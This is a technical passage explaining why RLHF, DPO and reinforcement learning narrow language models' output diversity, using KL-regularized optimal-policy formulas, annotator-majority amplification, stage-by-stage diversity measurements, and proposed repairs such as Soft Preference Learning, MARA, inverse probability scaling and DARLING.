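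$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\cdot e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

The first factor is how much more often the reference model gives A than B. The second depends on the difference between their scores.

### Two ways to lose a good answer

Suppose the reference model gives A and B equally often, and A scores 0.1 points higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means 52.5% of people prefer A, so the answers are about equally good. With $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the best policy gives A $e^{100}$ (about $10^{43}$) times as often as B.

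A larger $\beta$ would protect B, but also bad answers. The table shows how many times more often the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer.

| $\beta$ | Two good answers, 0.1 points apart | A good and a bad answer, 1 point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | $10^{43}$ |
| 0.001 | $10^{43}$ | $10^{434}$ |

At $\beta=0.1$ the policy keeps both good answers and almost never gives the bad one. But this works only because the reward gap between the good answers and the bad one is ten times the gap between the two good answers. If a reward model's errors are as large as the differences in quality, no value of $\beta$ will separate the errors from those differences.

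Suppose A and B have the same score. The second factor is then 1, so the best policy gives the two answers in the same proportion as the reference model does, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model gives 49 detailed answers for every brief one, so does the best policy. Equal scores are normal in math and programming, where an automatic check gives every correct answer a reward of 1. Training then removes wrong answers but never makes a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one.

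When both the scores and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which answer ends up more likely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode had a reward of 0.75 and the other 1, but the reference model produced the first about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at $\beta=0.25/\ln 6.7$, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the more likely mode did switch somewhere between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$.

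### Why a tiny probability is no protection

With a KL penalty, every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero. But that probability can be far too small to prevent collapse in practice. At odds of $10^{43}$ to 1 against answer B, a policy that had produced a billion answers per second since the Big Bang, or about $4\times10^{26}$ in total, would almost certainly never have given B.

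Some developers swap the two distributions inside the KL penalty, which gives the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. They hope that this will make the policy cover every mode. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest score that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, B gets about 0.5% of the output. This is far better than one in $10^{43}$, but it is still a heavy penalty for a trivial difference. With equal scores, the forward KL also leaves the reference model's proportions unchanged.

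### How a 60% majority gets 98% of the output

The scores come from people's choices, so the same formula shows what happens when people disagree. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the detailed answer to the brief one, a well-fitted Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this into the ratio formula gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{detailed})}{\pi^*(\text{brief})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{detailed})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{brief})}\Big(\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

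Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this result for both RLHF and DPO, which have the same best policy. They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the majority's odds to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the detailed answer's share of the output is:

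| Annotators who prefer detail | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | Over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.9999% |

The formula's result doesn't depend on why 60% chose detail. Even if the annotators found both answers fine most of the time and only slightly preferred detail, the policy would still almost never give a brief answer.

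The loss can also make a policy worse at solving problems. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. Suppose one problem can only be solved with coordinates. At $\beta=0.1$, the policy tries coordinates in 1.7% of attempts, so it has only a 24% chance of trying them at least once in 16 attempts. A policy that kept the 60/40 split would almost always try them at least once.

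### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty's double role. It equals the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is high when the policy gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely, minus the entropy $H(\pi)$, which is high when the policy spreads its output over many answers. A single $\beta$ controls both. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each its own strength:

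$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives ordinary training. With $\alpha=1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, an answer preferred by a 60% majority makes up 60% of the output.

Proportional output can make bad answers much more likely. The new policy is the ordinary one with every probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and rescaled. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, an answer that was a million times less likely than the best one becomes only about four times less likely. Bad answers vastly outnumber good ones, so together they could make up much of the output. The policy would also reproduce annotators' mistakes. If 10% of annotators pressed the wrong button, the policy would give the wrong answer 10% of the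 time. Slocum and colleagues found that values of $\alpha$ between $\beta$ and 1 worked best, and they suggest that some amplification of the majority helps by filtering out label noise.

People usually get more varied text by raising the sampling temperature, which brings the probabilities of possible next words closer together at each step. One odd word can then make everything after it worse. Soft Preference Learning instead brings the probabilities of whole answers closer together, so the best answer remains the most likely one.

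The researchers compared the two approaches on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Soft Preference Learning gave a better tradeoff between quality and variety than raising the temperature in all nine combinations. In six, it also beat DPO combined with other sampling methods, which limit the choice of words at each step. On hard grade-school math problems, it solved 10% more than ordinary DPO when each model had 128 attempts, and 4% more than DPO with a raised temperature. But ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Variety helps most when a problem is hard and a user or a program can check many attempts, and it can reduce accuracy when there is only one attempt.

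### Where in training the variety goes

Researchers noticed the loss of diversity before they worked out these explanations. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts.

Developers usually train a chatbot in several stages, so the policy may already have lost variety before a reward has any effect. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much variety was lost at each stage in Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published the intermediate versions. Two models with 7 billion parameters, Think and Instruct, both went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with automatically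 checked rewards. Think imitated reasoning written by two other models, while Instruct learned from a wider range of sources.

For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 answers and measured diversity as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows changes in diversity in percentage points, with the original model's diversity as 100%.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
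|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its diversity while imitating examples, before it had learned from any preferences or rewards, so changing the reward could not have prevented that loss. Later training preserves the narrowed proportions if scores are equal, according to the ratio formula. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, and training on broader examples restored part of the variety. DPO then removed much of it again. The DPO stage is the closest match to the theory of majority amplification, although the experiment doesn't test the formula directly.

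Versions trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the first two stages, kept 93% of the original diversity on average. They were much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems compared with 93% for Think. Reinforcement learning can still reduce diversity, and it removed another 37 points from Instruct on those math problems. It was run without a KL penalty, so we can't tell from these results how well such a penalty preserves diversity.

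Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate out this part, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers only. After they excluded wrong answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in math, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. So on most of these tasks, the models gave fewer kinds of correct answer as well as fewer errors.

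The trained models' stories beat the original model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but they had embeddings that were much closer together. Think's stories used more varied wording than the original model's but were more alike in meaning, so counting different words would have missed the loss of diversity. The average distance between embeddings doesn't show which kinds of answer disappeared. A policy could keep 90% of its diversity and still lose the one viewpoint a particular user wanted.

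### Can a prompt bring the lost answers back?

A narrow default matters more when users can't override it with instructions. The one-sided training that Dierking and colleagues tested also made models less likely to follow such instructions, on questions like whether to put personal goals or the group first. Before this training, a Llama model followed instructions to choose according to either side on 88% of new questions. After supervised fine-tuning on one side, this fell to 0.9%.

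The model could still express the other view to some extent. When it answered in its own words instead of choosing an option, its replies still leaned toward the requested side on average, though less strongly than before. Training it to recognize which answer matched which view raised how often it followed multiple-choice instructions to 95%. It still chose the originally trained side on 90% of questions when given no instruction. So a user may be able to recover a dropped answer by asking for it, but only if training preserves or restores the model's ability to follow such requests.

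To test how RLHF responds to divided annotators, the researchers also flipped some of the preferences used to train the reward model, then trained policies with the KL penalty at its weakest setting. The table shows how often the policy assigned a higher probability to the majority's side on new questions.

| Annotators on the majority's side | Questions where the policy favored that side |
|---|---|
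| 100% | 92% |
| 75% | 93% |
| 55% | 70% |

A 75% majority had about the same effect as a unanimous one. These figures are counts of questions, not shares of output, so they don't directly test the prediction that 60% becomes 98%. The reward models also had to generalize from about 240 questions per topic. With a 55/45 split, they often failed to identify the majority side, which limited how far the policy could move toward it.

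### A score for one answer can't ask for variety

Suppose a policy gives A with probability $p$ and B with probability $1-p$. Its average score is

$$p\,r(A)+(1-p)\,r(B).$$

If answers A and B both score 1, a policy that always gives A gets the same average score as one that mixes the two in any proportion. If A scores even slightly higher, always giving A is best. When each answer's score is fixed, no mixture can average more than the higher of the two scores.

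Variety is a property of a set of answers, so a reward model that scores each answer separately can't measure it. Something else has to favor variety, such as an entropy term, a KL penalty, or a reward that changes with how often an answer appears. The next three methods each use one of these approaches.

### Equalizing the rewards of good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to choose rewards that make the best policy give all good answers equally often. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), needs a threshold $\tau$ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, $z$. The new reward is

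$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau,\\ r(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

Putting $\bar r$ into the formula for the best policy cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good answer gets the same probability. If the reference model gives a detailed answer 49 times as often as a brief one, the brief answer gets a bonus of $\beta\ln 49$, which is 0.39 points at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.004 at $\beta=0.001$. MARA still scores answers one at a time, so it depends on the KL penalty to produce varied answers from these adjusted scores.

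In a simple test, a language model had to write either 1 or 2 in a given format, and either number earned full reward. After ordinary training, the model wrote only one of the two numbers in all but one run. With MARA, the model wrote both about equally often in many runs and still got the format right.

The gains were smaller and less consistent on open-ended chat prompts. The table compares MARA with the original model and RLOO, the standard method that MARA modifies. The separate reward model in the second column was not used in training.

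| Method | Score from the training reward model | Score from a separate reward model | Functionally distinct answers | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, ordinary KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored slightly lower on the reward model it was trained on and higher on the separate one. It also produced more distinct answers, although the gain with the ordinary KL penalty is about as large as the measurement uncertainty. Diversity of meaning, measured with embeddings, did not recover at all. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules, but on one task they covered fewer regions of chemical space (59 versus 67).

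One likely reason for these mixed results is that MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual answers, not kinds of answer. If there are a thousand good ways to write the detailed answer and ten to write the brief one, about 99% of outputs will be detailed. The bonus is also larger for answers that are less likely under the reference model, and longer texts are usually less likely, so MARA may favor long or oddly worded answers that pass the threshold. Finally, MARA makes an excellent answer no more likely than one that barely passes the threshold.

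### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu look at how training reaches its result. Suppose a policy adjusts a separate number for each outcome and converts these numbers into probabilities in the usual way. If it follows the gradient of the average reward, with no KL penalty, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

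where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average. Two equally good outcomes have the same $a$, but the more common one has a larger $p$, so its lead grows.

Suppose an untrained robot passes the pillar on the right in 6% of runs, passes it on the left in 4%, and crashes in the rest. A safe run gets a reward of 1 and a crash gets 0. Solving the equation gives the following results.

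| Runs that succeed | Share of successful runs on the right |
|---|---|
| 10% (at the start) | 60% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

The robot nearly stops using the left path, although the two paths always earn the same reward. With a KL penalty and equal scores, the best policy restores the original 60/40 split, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is unavoidable with or without the penalty. But a weak penalty may act too slowly to bring the left path back before training ends. This could help explain why nearly all the ordinary runs in the test with 1 and 2 settled on one number.

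Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its probability. The extra factor of $p_i$ then cancels, and training comes to rest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}.$$

The robot would then pass on each side half the time and never crash. In practice, the method generates a group of answers to the same prompt and estimates each outcome's probability as its share of the group. The researchers built this into GRPO, a popular training method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average.

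They tested the resulting method, IPS-GRPO, on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions and measured what percentage of those solutions the trained language model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagrams that fit some experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

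These are the largest gains among the three repairs, though they depend on the settings. On the causal puzzle, groups of four answers raised the figure only to 17.6%, because four answers give a poor estimate of how common each solution is. Groups of 32 raised it to between 26% and 35%, depending on the minimum probability the method could divide by.

The drug-design results are harder to interpret. On one task, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules above a strict threshold, while the standard method, REINVENT, found 418. But GX-Chen and colleagues report 1,614 for REINVENT and 1,796 for MARA on a task with the same name and threshold. The set-ups may differ, so these numbers don't show that IPS-GRPO is better than MARA, or even better than a well-tuned version of REINVENT.

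Another problem with applying the method to chatbots is deciding when two answers count as the same outcome. If a group consists of 16 differently worded essays, each has a frequency of 1/16, so dividing each reward by that frequency leaves their relative rewards unchanged, even if all 16 make the same argument.

The second problem is that producing answers in proportion to their reward makes sense only if a reward of zero means an answer is worthless. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Answers scored 1 and 0 would get 100% and 0% of the output. Adding ten points to both scores would leave every predicted preference the same but change the split to 52% and 48%. Many weak answers can also crowd out a strong one. If one answer earns 1 and 99 others earn 0.1 each, the best answer appears only 9% of the time.

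### Comparing answers within a batch

Training can also reward an answer for differing from the others in its batch. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to the same prompt, seven detailed and one brief, and each has a quality score of 1. A simple rule would multiply each answer's score by the share of the other seven that are of a different kind. The brief answer then gets a reward of 1 and each detailed answer gets 1/7, so training makes brief answers more common. Once there are four of each, every answer gets 4/7 and training no longer favors either kind.

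*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces a method of this type, DARLING. A separate model classifies which answers differ in meaning, and training uses the result to adjust the quality reward. DARLING avoids the problem with the 16 essays because rewording the same argument doesn't make it a new kind of answer.

The researchers trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on competition math and compared DARLING with GRPO. The gains are averages over four sets of problems.

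| Measure | Gain with 4 billion parameters | Gain with 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt is correct | 3.5 points | 1.9 points |
| At least one of 128 attempts is correct | 7.6 points | 10.2 points |

Rewarding variety improved even the models' first attempts, perhaps because they explored more approaches during training. The gains were largest on the hardest set of problems. But a competition problem normally has one correct answer, so these results measure variety in how a model searches for it. They don't show whether a chatbot would keep several acceptable answers to a question about gifts.

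The main drawback is the extra model that compares meaning. It must run throughout training, and the policy can exploit its mistakes. If the extra model classifies a change of tone as a change of meaning, the policy can earn the reward by varying its tone. Some comparisons may also have no right answer, such as whether two stories with the same plot and different characters are really different.

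### When the reward model rejects a good behavior

All three repairs take the reward model's view of what is good as given. Take the earlier centroid reward with 70% of its good examples on the right. It scores the right path at $-0.36$, the left at $-1.96$ and driving into the pillar at $-0.16$, the highest of the three. If these are the only possible paths and the reference model takes them equally often, the best policies are:

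| Training method | Right | Left | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\beta=0.1$ | 12% | Almost 0% | 88% |
| MARA with a threshold of $-2$ | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Inverse probability scaling, after adding 2 to each score | 47% | 1% | 52% |

MARA restores the left path only because its threshold is low enough to admit every path. Any higher threshold that excludes the left path still admits paths into the pillar. With inverse probability scaling, the robot rarely takes the left path because that path's reward is low, and it hits the pillar about half the time.

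A batch reward that multiplies quality by novelty would also do little to restore the left path, because the path's low quality score limits how much novelty can raise its reward. Adding a separate novelty bonus could restore the path, but the robot would get the same bonus for crashing in a new way.
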